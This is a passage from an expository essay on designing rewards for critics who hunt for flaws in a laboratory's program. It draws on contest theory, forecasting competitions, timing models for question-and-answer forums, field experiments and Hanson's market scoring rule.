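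Their model assumes that all potential entrants are equally able and differ only in how hard they choose to work. They suggest this assumption fits product reviews better than tasks that need rare expertise. An entry fee may be riskier for a buyer looking for critics with unusual knowledge, since it could drive away someone who does not yet know how good she is. Contractors who already complain of unpaid hours might also object to paying for the chance to work.

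The buyer could also split the money into several prizes. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) analyzes how to divide a fixed sum to get the most total effort from people who know their own ability but not their rivals'. A single prize is best, whatever the spread of abilities, unless each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, in which case several prizes can be better.

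A second prize gives middling critics a realistic chance of winning something, but it gives the ablest critics less reason to come first. When work gets harder as it goes on, the ablest critics have already reached the hard part, so a smaller first prize reduces their effort only a little. Middling critics have done less and can more easily do more. The tenth hour of reading code is probably more tiring than the first, so a buyer who wants a program read widely has some reason to offer a second prize. A buyer who will act only on the single best report has less reason, because the theorem is about total effort.

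### Exaggerated confidence

A single prize also leads critics to misstate their confidence. Suppose ten critics all believe there is a 60% chance that the program has a serious bug. Once the truth is known, the buyer scores each stated probability with the quadratic rule and gives $1,000 to the critic with the highest score, splitting it if there is a tie. If all ten state 60%, each gets $100. If one of them states 100% instead, she has the best score whenever there is a bug, so she has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize and expects $600.

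The table compares her two choices when the other nine state 60%. The last row is for a lottery, explained below.

| | She states 60% | She states 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if there is a bug | 0.84 | 1 |
| Score if there is none | 0.64 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Expected share of the prize, highest score wins | 10% | 60% |
| Expected share of the prize, lottery | 10% | 8.4% |

A critic who exaggerates her forecast lowers her average score, as a proper scoring rule should ensure. But the prize depends only on who comes first, and she can never come first alone if she gives the same forecast as nine others. Even stating 0% would work better for her than honesty, because she would win alone four times in ten.

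The other critics can work this out too. In one equilibrium, six of the ten critics state 100% and four state 0%, and each again expects $100. A critic who switched from 100% to 0% would expect $80, one who switched from 0% to 100% would expect about $86, and one who went back to 60% would never win. The average of the ten statements is 60% here, but the buyer cannot learn what any critic believes from that critic's statement, and the average may be wrong when critics hold different beliefs.

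Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should usually exaggerate towards 0 or 100%, even under a proper scoring rule. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski and colleagues proved that no rule for picking the winner can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest unless it involves chance.

They fix this with a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting). A forecaster's chance of winning is 1/n, plus 1/n times the difference between her quadratic score and the average score of the others. Her chance rises in proportion to her own score, so stating what she believes maximises both her expected score and her chance of winning. In the example, a critic who states 100% has an 11.6% chance of winning if there is a bug and a 3.6% chance if there is none. Her average chance is 8.4%, compared with 10% if she reports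 honestly.

The lottery also keeps risk-averse critics from moving their forecasts towards 50%. A critic either wins the prize or doesn't, so she only wants to maximize her chance of winning.

However, the lottery gives her much less reason to find out the truth. If she studied the program until she was certain, she would always win a highest-score contest against nine rivals stating 60%, and so earn $1,000. Under the lottery, her average chance of winning would rise from 10% to 12.4%, which is worth $24. Paying each critic $100 times her quadratic score would give the same average incentive with less luck. The lottery is more useful when only one person can win, for instance when the prize is a long-term contract. Even then, accuracy only weakly affects who wins. Witkowski and colleagues show that for two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no other rule that keeps forecasters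 honest is more likely to select the more accurate one.

Asking many questions makes the selection more reliable. The buyer can run one lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that the number of questions needed to pick a nearly optimal forecaster grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, rather than to its square as the earlier analysis had suggested. With ten times as many critics, the buyer therefore needs about ten times as many questions. Using many questions keeps forecasters honest only if learning about one question would not change their beliefs about the others. Questions about the same program may fail this test, because finding one careless error suggests there are more.

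### Hiding progress and sharing the prize

In a race to find a flaw, critics also learn from one another's failures. If two good critics have searched for a day and found nothing, each has reason to think there is nothing to find. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies a similar problem in contests for innovation prizes, where nobody knows at first whether the invention is possible. Applying its results to critics is an inference, but critics also don't know at first whether the flaw exists.

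Suppose there is an 80% chance that the program has a serious flaw, and the buyer offers $4,000 for finding it. Two critics can each search for up to two days. A day's work costs a critic $600, and if the flaw exists, she has a 75% chance of finding it that day. Both find the first day worthwhile. Will a critic who found nothing on the first day work on the second?

The buyer can choose how to divide the prize and whether to announce results after the first day. The table gives the expected reward from a second day's work, before subtracting the $600. In the first row, the buyer has announced that neither critic found anything.

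| | First finder takes all | Finders share equally |
|---|---|---|
| Results announced | $375 | $375 |
| Results hidden | $234 | $797 |

When the critics hear that neither found the flaw, their belief that it exists falls from 80% to 20%. A critic who searches again has a 20% × 75% = 15% chance of finding it. If she does, she gets $4,000, or half of that if the other critic finds it on the same day, for an average of $2,500. A second day of searching is therefore worth $375 to her on average, and both critics stop.

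Hiding the results while keeping winner-take-all makes matters worse, because there is a 37.5% chance that the other critic has already found the flaw, in which case the second day earns nothing. Sharing the prize while announcing results does not help either. If both critics have failed, the calculation is the same as before. If one has succeeded, the other knows the flaw exists and can expect $1,500 from finding it again, so she spends a day on work the buyer doesn't need.

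Doing both makes a second day of searching worthwhile. A critic who doesn't know how her colleague did allows for the 37.5% chance that he succeeded. If he did, the flaw certainly exists, and her second day is worth 75% of $2,000, or $1,500. If he failed, it is worth $375. The weighted average is $797, so she keeps searching. This raises the chance that somebody finds the flaw from 75% to just under 80%. The critics pay for much of this improvement, since each expects to earn about $754 after costs, compared with $900 in the announced race.

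Halac and colleagues derive a general condition for N critics who search continuously and may stop at any time. Suppose the flaw exists and all the other critics have found it, so a critic who finds it would get 1/N of the prize. If another hour of searching would still earn her more than it costs, hiding results and sharing the prize equally is best among the rules they consider. If an hour would not be worthwhile even for half the prize, the announced winner-take-all race is best. Between these cases, the buyer should share the prize and say nothing until a certain number of critics have succeeded. For example, suppose the prize is $4,000, an hour of searching costs a critic $60, and she has a 5% chance of finding the flaw in that hour if it exists. The hour is worth $200 if she would get the whole prize, $67 for a third and $50 for a quarter, so the buyer should make its announcement when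 three critics have found the flaw.

In the paper's model, an announced race is best if everyone is certain that the flaw exists, because failures then discourage nobody. Adding critics to an announced race does not make it more likely that somebody eventually finds the flaw. The critics all give up once their shared belief that it exists falls to the same level, however many there are, and a larger group just reaches that level sooner. In a hidden contest with sharing, a few more critics can raise the chance of success, and in one of the paper's numerical examples the best number is three.

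In theory, hiding results and sharing the prize is better when success is worth enough to the buyer to justify a large prize, as may well be the case for a bug that could wipe a laboratory's storage. But the theory assumes that the buyer wants only one success and can keep it secret. A laboratory that visibly repairs the program will reveal that someone has found the bug. Sharing the prize also tempts a critic who finds the flaw to tell a friend, so that together they collect two shares. And hiding results prevents critics from building on each other's partial findings, which matters when those findings are more valuable together than separately.

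*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested the theory on 56 volunteers in Alaska. Participants drew poker chips from a bag of 20, and a green chip could win a prize of $40. There was a 20% chance that the bag contained no green chips. Each draw cost $6. Participants said in advance whether they would draw again if their first draw failed, under each combination of sharing and disclosure and for several proportions of green chips. The terms match the example above, with dollar amounts one hundredth the size.

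When three-quarters of the chips in a good bag were green, the share of participants willing to draw again was about 60 percentage points higher in the hidden contest with sharing than in the announced race after both players had failed. The theory had predicted an advantage for the hidden contest in this case. When only a quarter were green, the theory slightly favoured the announced race, but the experiment found no significant difference. Many people also drew again in the hidden winner-take-all contest, where they should have stopped. Overall, hiding results worked better than predicted. But drawing a chip cost participants only a few dollars, whereas a critic might need a day to read code. Participants also all met the four contests in the same order, although they could go back and change their answers.

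### What larger rewards bought

Field experiments give a better idea of what people do when the work takes real skill. *Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2008) tested whether higher prices led to better answers at Google Answers, a paid question service that closed in 2006. Once an approved researcher locked a question, nobody else could submit a paid answer to it, so the experiment shows the effect of a larger payment without competition.

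The team took 100 real questions from a library's reference service and posted them in 2005. Some offered $20, some $30, and some $20 plus a promised $10 tip. For half of the questions with a tip, the tip depended on a good answer. Researchers answered 76 of the 100 questions. Eight trained raters, who did not know the price, scored the 75 usable answers and another 125 from the site's archive. Across all 200, answers were about 13 words longer for each extra dollar in price, but no better in quality. Promised tips had no significant effect on quality either. Researchers with better reputations gave better answers.

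The evidence that higher prices lead to longer answers is weaker than it looks, because it comes mainly from the archive, where customers had set their own prices and may have offered more for questions that needed long answers. In the 75 experimental answers alone, a higher price had no significant effect on length. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who do not know how to improve an answer make it longer to justify the fee. In an experiment by Harper and colleagues, higher prices did bring better ratings, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the raters, who were English undergraduates rather than people trained in library work, were rewarding effort and length. If so, a buyer who pays for quality as judged by untrained raters may mostly be paying for longer answers.

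Liu and colleagues ran their experiment on Taskcn, a Chinese site where anyone could submit a solution within a week and one winner took the reward. In June 2009 they posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks, with rewards of either 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44). Raters who did not know the purpose of the study later scored the submissions.

Tripling the reward brought in about ten more submissions for each translation task, but only about three of these were genuine attempts. The rest were machine translations or copies. Across the experiment, only 533 of the 3,671 submitted translations were genuine. Telling them apart was fairly easy in 2009, when machine translations typically scored 2 out of 7 and genuine ones 5. A laboratory offering a large prize today would have to sort through AI-written flaw reports, which can look much more convincing.

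The larger reward also raised the average quality of genuine translations by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. The best submission improved by a similar amount, though the evidence for that was weaker. But people who entered several tasks did no better work for 300 yuan than for 100, so the larger reward seems to have attracted better translators rather than making the same ones try harder. For the programming tasks, the improvement in quality was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions*, DiPalantino and Vojnovic predict diminishing returns, with each doubling of the reward adding about the same number of entrants. Data from Taskcn fitted this prediction better for more experienced users.

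Most solutions on Taskcn were visible to later entrants, so Liu and colleagues could test how a strong early entry affects the rest of the contest. In 80 of the translation tasks, they posed as a participant and submitted an early, professional-looking translation. These tasks each attracted about 1.3 fewer genuine translations, a substantial loss when a typical task drew only about five. The genuine translations scored about 0.6 points lower, and the best of them about 0.5 points lower. Experienced users were less likely to enter, but this explains only part of the drop in quality, because people who entered tasks both with and without the planted translation did worse work when it was there.

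This may not matter much to a buyer who needs one good translation. The winners that the team chose from the real submissions were on average no better than the early entry. A laboratory that wants independent opinions about a dangerous program has more to lose, because its best critics may leave once they see a strong report. It can keep the reports private, but critics may still react to knowing who else is competing. Submissions on TopCoder are sealed, but one study that Liu and colleagues cite found that highly rated contestants tended to register early, which deterred others from entering.

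## When do contributors respond at once, and when do they wait?

A critic who finds something can report it at once or wait to see what others report. Waiting lets her combine her finding with theirs into a stronger report, but the buyer may have made its decision by then. Jain, Chen and Parkes modelled this choice in *Designing Incentives for Online Question and Answer Forums* (2009) for Yahoo! Answers, where people answered strangers' questions for points. They proved stronger results in a longer version, *Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums* (2014). In their model, people already have their information and choose when to share it, whereas most theories of contests are about how hard people will work.

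### The model

Suppose the laboratory asks what its file-clearing program does when the network goes down. Three answerers each know one relevant fact that the other two don't, and all three know this. The question can stay open from Monday to Friday. Each answerer picks one day to answer and can first read whatever the others posted on earlier days. Answering takes no effort.

Each answer includes the facts from all earlier answers. Someone who posts on Tuesday, for example, adds her fact to Monday's. If several people post on the same day, the buyer combines their facts, and in the model each of their answers has the value of the combined facts.

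The buyer has learned enough once the value of the answers reaches a threshold. The answerers don't know the threshold, but they know it is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the value of all the facts together. If the answers have reached the threshold at the end of a day, the buyer closes the question and pays. All the facts together always reach it, so the buyer eventually gets a good enough answer and cares only about how soon.

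In general there are n answerers and up to T rounds, and any j facts have a total value of v(j). A round that raises the total from v(a) to v(b) is the one that closes the question with probability (v(b) − v(a))/v(n). The facts are complements if each adds more value than the one before, and substitutes if each adds less. The example uses these values:

| Facts known | Total value, complements | Total value, substitutes |
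|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

Two complementary facts are therefore enough for the buyer half the time, and two substitutes are enough five-sixths of the time. In both cases, the buyer wants everyone to answer on Monday.

### One prize for the best answer

The best-answer rule gives the whole reward to the answer with the highest total value and breaks ties at random. Because later answers include the information in earlier ones, the winner is always someone who answered on the day the question closed. If the prize is $3,600 and all three contributors answer on Monday, each has a one in three chance of winning, worth $1,200 on average.

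Suppose the facts are complements and one answerer waits until Tuesday, while the other two answer on Monday and bring the value to 3. Half the time that is enough for the buyer, and the answerer who waited gets nothing. The other half of the time, she posts the only answer on Tuesday, it contains all three facts, and she wins. Waiting raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2. The others can work this out too, so nobody answers until Friday. Answering alone before then would be a mistake, because a single fact is enough for the buyer only one time in six.

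With substitutes, all three contributors answer on Monday. If one waits while the other two answer, she wins only if their two facts were not enough, so waiting halves her chance from one in three to one in six. The three also can't settle on a later day. If they all planned to answer on Wednesday, one of them could answer on Tuesday and win half the time.

The same reasoning works for any number of people. An answerer's chance of winning is the average value of the facts posted in her round, divided by v(n). Complements add the most value at the end, so everyone wants to be in the last group, while substitutes add the most at the start. Jain and colleagues prove that under the best-answer rule, the only equilibrium is for everyone to answer in the last round if the facts are complements and in the first if they are substitutes. They use a strict form of equilibrium, in which each person's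 plan must still be her best choice from any point in the week onwards. For complements, this is the worst possible result for the buyer, which waits until Friday even if one fact on Monday would have met its threshold.

Some data from Naver Knowledge-iN, a Korean site where askers can choose more than one best answer, fit the idea that late answers have an advantage. In its C++ programming forum, askers chose the last answer as a best answer 69% of the time and the next-to-last 51% of the time, according to a study that Jain and colleagues cite. But the same pattern would appear if askers closed their questions once a good answer arrived, and it doesn't show that anyone waited on purpose.

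### Several equal prizes

The approval-voting rule gives an equal reward to each of the k best answers, where k is more than one but less than the number of answerers. With three answerers, k must be 2, so the buyer splits its $3,600 into two prizes of $1,800. If all three answer at the same time, each has a two in three chance of a prize and so again earns $1,200 on average.

With complements, a contributor who is the only one to wait still finds the question open half the time, and she is then certain to win a prize. But the prize is now $1,800, so waiting earns her only $900 on average, and it is an equilibrium for contributors to answer together on Monday.

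Unfortunately, answering together on Friday is also an equilibrium. Someone who answered before the others would win a prize only if her single fact was enough for the buyer. Otherwise the other two would take both prizes. Answering early earns her an average of $300 with complements and $900 with substitutes, where one fact is enough half the time. Both amounts are less than the $1,200 she gets by answering with the others. Splitting the prize therefore makes late answering possible for substitutes, which the single prize had ruled out.

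Jain and colleagues give the general conditions. When facts are complements, everyone waits for the last round if the last fact adds more than k/n of the total value. Otherwise, it is an equilibrium for everyone to answer together in any given round. When facts are substitutes, everyone answers in the first round if the first fact is worth more than k/n of the total value. If it is worth less, it is an equilibrium for everyone to answer together in any given round.

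More prizes therefore encourage immediate answers when facts are complements and discourage them when facts are substitutes. Jain and colleagues calculate that with ten answerers and complements, where each fact is worth twice as much as the one before, the buyer needs at least six prizes to make immediate answering an equilibrium. With substitutes, where each fact is worth half as much as the one before, the buyer can offer at most five prizes if immediate answering is to be the only equilibrium. A buyer that doesn't know which kind of facts it will get can't choose a number of prizes that suits both.

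### Paying for the value each round added

The proportional-share rule divides a fixed reward among rounds of answers according to the value each round added, and people who answer in the same round share equally. Suppose three people are competing for $3,600. One answers on Monday and brings the value to 1, and the other two answer on Tuesday and bring it to 6. The first person gets a sixth of the reward, or $600, and the other two get $1,500 each.

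With complements, a contributor who waits while the others answer finds the question still open half the time. Her fact then adds 3 of the 6 units of value and earns her half the reward, so her average share is 1/4, or $900. If she instead answers before the others, she has a one in six chance that her fact is enough and she takes the whole reward. Otherwise she gets a sixth. Her average share is then 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/6 = 11/36, or $1,100. Both shares are below the 1/3 she gets by answering with the others, so answering together is an equilibrium on any day of the week, including Friday.

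The early answerer's share is 11/36 if the other two then answer together. It would rise to 13/36 if they answered on separate days, which would make going first worthwhile. But once one fact is out, neither of the other two wants to be last. If one answered a day before the other, the earlier would expect 7/15 of the reward and the later 3/10, so both answer the next day and expect 5/12 each. Jain and colleagues prove that the remaining answerers always move together when values grow in this pattern, with the second fact adding twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

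With substitutes, the rule strongly favours speed. If only one contributor waits, she has a one in six chance of finding the question still open and would then get a sixth of the reward, so she averages 1/36 of the reward, or $100. For any set of substitutes, the only equilibrium is for everyone to answer on the first day.

The table gives average earnings in the example, and the last column shows the days on which all three might answer in equilibrium.

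| Rule and type of fact | Answers with the others | Answers alone, later | Answers alone, earlier | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, complements | $1,200 | $1,800 | $600 | Friday |
| Best answer, substitutes | $1,200 | $600 | $1,800 | Monday |
| Approval voting, complements | $1,200 | $900 | $300 | any |
| Approval voting, substitutes | $1,200 | $300 | $900 | any |
| Proportional share, complements | $1,200 | $900 | $1,100 | any |
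| Proportional share, substitutes | $1,200 | $100 | $2,700 | Monday |

Proportional share looks like the best of the three rules here, but it also requires the buyer to quantify what each round added. The other two only require the buyer to say when it has learned enough.

### When the last fact is worth too much

Under proportional share, if everyone else answers at once, a contributor gains by waiting when the last fact adds more than 1/√n of the total value, where n is the number of contributors. That limit is 58% with three contributors and 32% with ten. Under approval voting with k prizes, the limit is k/n, or 60% with ten contributors and six prizes. Under the best-answer rule the limit is 1/n, and the last fact always adds more than that when the facts are complements.

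Suppose each fact is worth twice as much as the one before. The last fact then adds slightly more than half the total value, however many facts there are. Proportional share barely supports immediate answering with three people, because the last fact adds 57.1% of the total, just under the limit of 57.7%. It fails to do so with four people, because the last fact then adds 53%, which is above the limit of 50%.

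Sometimes some people answer early and others wait. Jain and colleagues give an example in which the first fact brings 19% of the value, the second 21% and the third 60%. If all three people planned to answer together, one could gain by going later and one by going earlier. In the stable outcome, one person answers early and gets an average of 34.4% of the reward, while the other two wait until the last round and average 32.8% each.

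The two critics who each noticed half of the file-clearing bug are an extreme case. Suppose either fact alone is worth 1% of the pair. If both report on Monday, each gets half the reward. If one waits instead, there is a 99% chance that the question is still open on Tuesday, and her report then earns 99% of the reward. Waiting gives her about 98% on average, so both wait until Friday. Two people will both wait whenever one fact alone is worth less than about 29% of the pair. Approval voting can't help, because two prizes for two people would mean paying everyone. The laboratory would want to hear about this bug early, but none of the three rules gives the critics a reason to report it before the last day.

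### Why no rule always brings immediate answers

Jain and colleagues asked whether some other rule could make immediate answering the only equilibrium for every set of values. They proved that no rule can do so if it meets three conditions:

- **Anonymity.** Payment depends on what people did, whoever they are.
- **Time-invariance.** If everyone answers a day later, the payments stay the same.
- **Value monotonicity.** A person who contributed more never gets less than one who contributed less, and the biggest difference in contribution leads to a difference in pay for at least some thresholds.

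A rule can measure a contribution by the answer's total value, by what the answer added to earlier ones, or by something in between. The best-answer, approval-voting and proportional-share rules all meet the three conditions.

In the proof, the reward is a fixed sum. Suppose a rule meets the conditions and makes Monday an equilibrium, and suppose the three answerers all plan to answer on Tuesday. If one of them gained by waiting until Wednesday, then by time-invariance she would also gain by waiting until Tuesday when the others answer on Monday, and Monday would not be an equilibrium. So she could gain only by answering early. But with complements, someone who answers first and alone has contributed less than anyone else, so she gets less than a third of the reward if all three facts come in. She can do better only if the buyer closes the question before then, and the values can make this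 arbitrarily rare. If they are 1, 3 and 100, the first two facts are enough only 3% of the time. With complements this strong, she does better to answer with the others, so Tuesday is also an equilibrium.

Combining the rules does not get around the theorem. Yahoo! Answers gave two points for any answer and ten more for the best one. With the complements in the example, answering together would earn 5.3 points on average and waiting alone would earn 6, so two points are too few to stop people from waiting. A buyer with $3,600 could instead spend half on equal payments of $600 to everyone who answers in time and half on a prize. Someone who waited alone would then average $1,200, the same as if she had answered with the others on Monday, so she would gain nothing by waiting. But someone who answered before the others would average only $900, so answering together on Friday would still be an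 equilibrium.

The theorem is about making immediate answering the *only* equilibrium. If reporting on Monday is one equilibrium among several, asking everyone to do it might be enough, since nobody gains by being the only one to ignore the request. With complements and a single prize, the request would probably fail, because a contributor who ignores it gains an extra $600.

### Rules that escape the theorem

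A buyer can get immediate answers by breaking some of the conditions, for example by paying only the people who answer in the first round, on Monday. Each person then does best to answer on Monday, whatever the others do. This rule breaks time-invariance, because the same answers earn nothing a day later. It also breaks value monotonicity, because a minor fact reported on Monday earns more than a vital one reported on Tuesday. The model doesn't show the rule's main drawback because it assumes that everyone has her fact on Monday. A real critic who found a dangerous bug on Wednesday would have no financial reason to report it, and nobody would earn anything by building on Monday's reports. Bug bounties that pay the first reporter apply the rule to each flaw separately, so a critic who finds a new flaw later can still be paid.

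The buyer could instead divide the reward equally among everyone who answers before the question closes. Waiting brings no advantage and risks missing the payment, so everyone answers on Monday. But someone who contributes a lot earns the same as someone who contributes little. In the model everyone has a useful fact, but in practice people with nothing to say would also answer. If seven of them joined the three real answerers, each person's share would fall from $1,200 to $360. Like the equal split, hourly pay has this weakness but gives critics no reason to hold back a finding.

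A more unusual rule in the 2014 paper ignores rounds with no answers and pays only the people who answered in the second-to-last remaining round, or everyone if they all answered in the same round. Nobody wants to answer after the rest, so answering on Monday is an equilibrium for any set of values. But answering on later days is also an equilibrium, and the rule can pay nothing to the person who supplied the most valuable fact.

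Shrinking the prize each day also breaks time-invariance. This idea is not in the paper, but its effect follows from the paper's model. With a single prize and the complements in the example, someone who waits alone wins half the time instead of a third, so waiting becomes unprofitable if the prize loses more than a third of its value overnight. If it loses more than half, answering on Monday becomes the only equilibrium, because even someone who answers alone on Monday does better than she would by answering with everyone else on Tuesday. The stronger the complements, the faster the prize must shrink. With values of 1, 3 and 100, it would have to lose 97% overnight to rule out later days, leaving almost nothing for a critic who needed until Thursday to understand the code.

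### How real critics differ

The model's biggest omission is effort. Suppose each answerer must do $900 worth of work to establish her fact, but can wait to see whether the buyer still needs it before starting. With a single prize and substitutes, the theory predicts that everyone answers on Monday. If she answers then with the others, she is left with $300 after costs. If she waits, five times in six the question closes and she does no work. One time in six she does the work, wins and keeps $2,700, so waiting earns her $450 on average. Waiting is more profitable whenever the work costs more than $720.

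If everyone waited, though, one person could gain by going first, so theory no longer predicts that they all answer on the same day. That may suit the buyer, since a critic who waits can avoid unnecessary work. Under proportional share, critics in this example still do better by answering on Monday. If only one critic waited and she found the question still open, she would get only $600 for her fact, which is less than the work costs her.

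The model also assumes that every answer is true. Under a single prize, the most complete answer wins, so a person with no information of her own could win by copying the earlier answers and adding an invented detail. Proportional share pays nothing for a pure copy, but it pays for an invention that the judge mistakes for new information. A buyer should also hesitate to push for speed when reports can be wrong. If a critic is 60% sure of a bug on Monday and spends Tuesday testing it, the laboratory may be better off waiting the extra day than getting an early false alarm.

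Critics, too, may not know whether their facts are complements or substitutes. Someone who notices the empty list of files to keep can't tell whether it is half of a serious bug or something three other people have already seen. Suppose she thinks the facts are complements with probability q, and otherwise substitutes, with the values in the example. If the others answer on Monday, waiting under the best-answer rule earns her 1800q + 600(1 − q) dollars on average. This is more than the $1,200 she earns by reporting at once when q is above one half, so she waits if she thinks complements are more likely. Under proportional share, waiting never earns her more than $900, so in this example she can report at once without guessing which kind she has.

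When critics respond also depends on what they believe about the buyer. Jain and colleagues point out that their results don't require every threshold to be equally likely. Under the best-answer rule, timing depends on whether each further fact is more or less likely than the one before to close the question. If critics know that the laboratory will halt the program at the first plausible warning, the first fact is the most likely to close the question, so they should hurry even if the facts are complements. The buyer then gets a faster response but acts on thin evidence.

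Finally, in the model every fact is equally valuable, but real findings vary in value. In a large laboratory trading experiment where people could choose when to act, those with the most extreme information tended to trade earliest, and many trades came close together in time (Park and Sgroi, 2011). If critics behave like traders, those with striking findings may report first, while those with ambiguous findings, which often make sense only in combination with others, may hold back. The comparison is loose, though, because traders profit from price changes.

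### Evidence on waiting

No experiment appears to have compared the three rules directly. In the nearest test, *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Jian and Sami, 2012), people in laboratory markets earned money by improving a shared forecast. When they traded in a fixed order, those with complementary information delayed more, as theory predicted, and the market took longer to combine what they knew. When they could trade at any time, the theory's predictions failed.

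This is weak evidence that critics will wait strategically, because most critics can report whenever they like. However, the markets with fixed turns combined people's information more accurately than the unstructured ones, so a buyer that makes critics report in turn may get better conclusions even if some hold back.

### Deadlines and sealed reports

If critics will wait until the last moment to report, the laboratory can set an earlier deadline. When reports are complements and there is a single prize, moving the deadline from Friday to Tuesday gets the laboratory every report three days sooner. In the model, this loses no information because the answerers already have their facts. Real critics are still searching, so a Tuesday deadline excludes anything that takes until Thursday to find. Critics must also believe the deadline is final. If the laboratory extends it whenever the reports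 are disappointing, they will learn to wait for the extension.

The buyer could also give critics different deadlines. The best-answer results still hold when people arrive and leave at different times. Someone with complementary information answers on the last day she is present. If the three answerers had to finish on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each would answer on her last day, and the later ones could build on the earlier answers. But their chances of winning would be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the buyer would have to rotate the order from task to task or pay the early ones more.

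An uncertain deadline encourages critics to report early. Suppose the laboratory announces that it will toss a coin each evening and close the question if the coin lands heads, whatever it has learned by then. With complements, the chance of winning for a critic who waits alone falls from 1/2 to 1/4, which is less than the 1/3 she gets by answering with the others on Monday. If everyone answers on Monday, the question closes anyway and the coin makes no difference. But if critics are slow for honest reasons, the laboratory may close the question before it gets the information it needs.

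Alternatively, the buyer can seal the reports so that critics can't read each other's until the question closes. A critic then can't strengthen her answer by waiting. If the judge also scores each report on its own merits, three equally useful facts are equally likely to win the prize whenever they arrive, so waiting only risks missing it. Sealing is not enough if the judge gives the prize to whichever report settled the matter, because a critic with complementary information would still want her report to come last.

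Sealing has a drawback that the model leaves out, because it assumes that each contributor knows her fact from the start. In the file-clearing program, a critic who read about the empty list might realise that she should check what the program does with files missing from the list. If the reports are sealed, she may never look. Jain and colleagues suggest that later work could study how one person's answer might prompt another's, and also how much effort the buyer needs to combine the pieces, which the model treats as effortless.

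*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes a field experiment that gives some idea of what a buyer gains and loses. The researchers ran a two-week contest on TopCoder to write a program for analysing genetic sequences, and divided 733 people who had signed up into three groups of nearly equal size. One group worked with sealed submissions. In another, everyone could read each submission as soon as it arrived. The third had sealed submissions for the first week and open ones for the second. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best was 100.

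| | Sealed | Sealed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

More people took part when submissions were sealed than when they were open, and they reported working longer, 14.1 hours each compared with 10.0 in the open group. They also tried a wider range of approaches. But the open group produced the best program, because its members could improve on one another's code. Of the 33 people who submitted in the open group, 30 had looked at earlier submissions. Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that the open group may have made fewer submissions partly because people held back to avoid helping their rivals, but the experiment did not measure this separately.

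Each arrangement had only one group, so chance could explain some of the differences. The open group also divided its money differently, with half going to people whose code the top finishers had used. An automatic test scored every program, so participants could reliably tell which earlier work was worth copying. Critics reading one another's reports on an unfamiliar program have no such test and could all be misled by the same mistake.

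A policy summary of Boudreau and Lakhani's study suggests that openness is more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that sealing may work better when none does, because people try more ideas. A laboratory with a program that nobody understands is closer to the second situation, at least at first. It could seal reports for two days so that critics search different parts of the code independently, then release the reports so that critics can look for connections. If the only prize came at the end of the week, critics might save their findings for the open phase. To discourage this, the laboratory could pay for the sealed reports before opening them, much as the TopCoder contest awarded prizes at the end of each week.

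## How can a buyer pay for what each piece of evidence adds?

The proportional-share rule pays for what each round of answers adds, but someone still has to measure that amount. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson described a way to get this measurement from the critics. Under his market scoring rule, critics revise one shared forecast, and the buyer pays each critic for how much her revision improved it. Hanson had forecasts of elections, wars and earthquakes in mind, so using the rule to check AI outputs is an extrapolation.

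### One shared forecast

Suppose the laboratory posts a 50% probability that its file-clearing program has a serious bug. A critic who disagrees replaces that figure with her own, and other critics can then revise hers. When the laboratory learns whether the bug exists, it scores every forecast with a proper scoring rule. It pays each critic her forecast's score minus the score of the one she replaced. If she made the forecast worse, she owes the laboratory the difference.

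The examples here use the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast, in bits, by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Doubling that probability, for example from 50% to 100%, earns one bit, and the laboratory pays $100 a bit.

| Revision to the probability of a bug | Pay if there is a bug | Pay if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, from 50% to 80% | $68 | −$132 |
| Ben, from 80% to 40% | −$100 | $158 |
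| Carla, from 40% to 90% | $117 | −$258 |
| Laboratory's total cost | $85 | −$232 |

Carla can't change the forecast she replaces, so she can only raise her pay by raising her own score. She expects the highest score when she states what she believes. If she believes the probability is 90%, she expects to earn about $79. A critic who agrees with the current forecast expects to earn nothing by changing it.

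The laboratory's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, because the ones in between cancel out. As Hanson puts it, each critic in effect pays off the one before her, and the laboratory pays off only the last. Starting from 50%, the laboratory can never pay more than $100, however many critics take part. Starting from 10%, it could pay up to $332 if there is a bug, but bugs are rarer in that case. Its expected cost is then at most $47, which is $100 times the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the starting forecast.

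The laboratory could instead pay each critic separately with an ordinary scoring rule. That would cost more with every critic added, and the laboratory would still have to combine the critics' different probabilities. Hanson points out that no good general way to do this exists. He lists three reasonable-sounding conditions for a combined forecast, and satisfying any two of them forces it to equal one person's forecast and ignore everyone else's.

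The main practical difficulty is that critics can lose money. Carla could owe $258, and Hanson would require her to deposit that amount in advance. Few contractors are likely to agree to this. The laboratory could give each critic a starting balance to bet with, but its costs would grow with the number of critics. The laboratory would also have to cap forecasts at, say, 99%, because under the logarithmic rule a critic who states 100% and is wrong owes an infinite amount.

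Two large forecasting projects that Hanson helped run did not test whether this kind of pay works. According to slides by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016), *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, the first, DAGGRE, had about 300 users a month and paid them a total of $3,000 a month, regardless of how well they forecast. Its successor, SciCast, planned for about 3,000 users and no pay.

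### Overlapping verdicts

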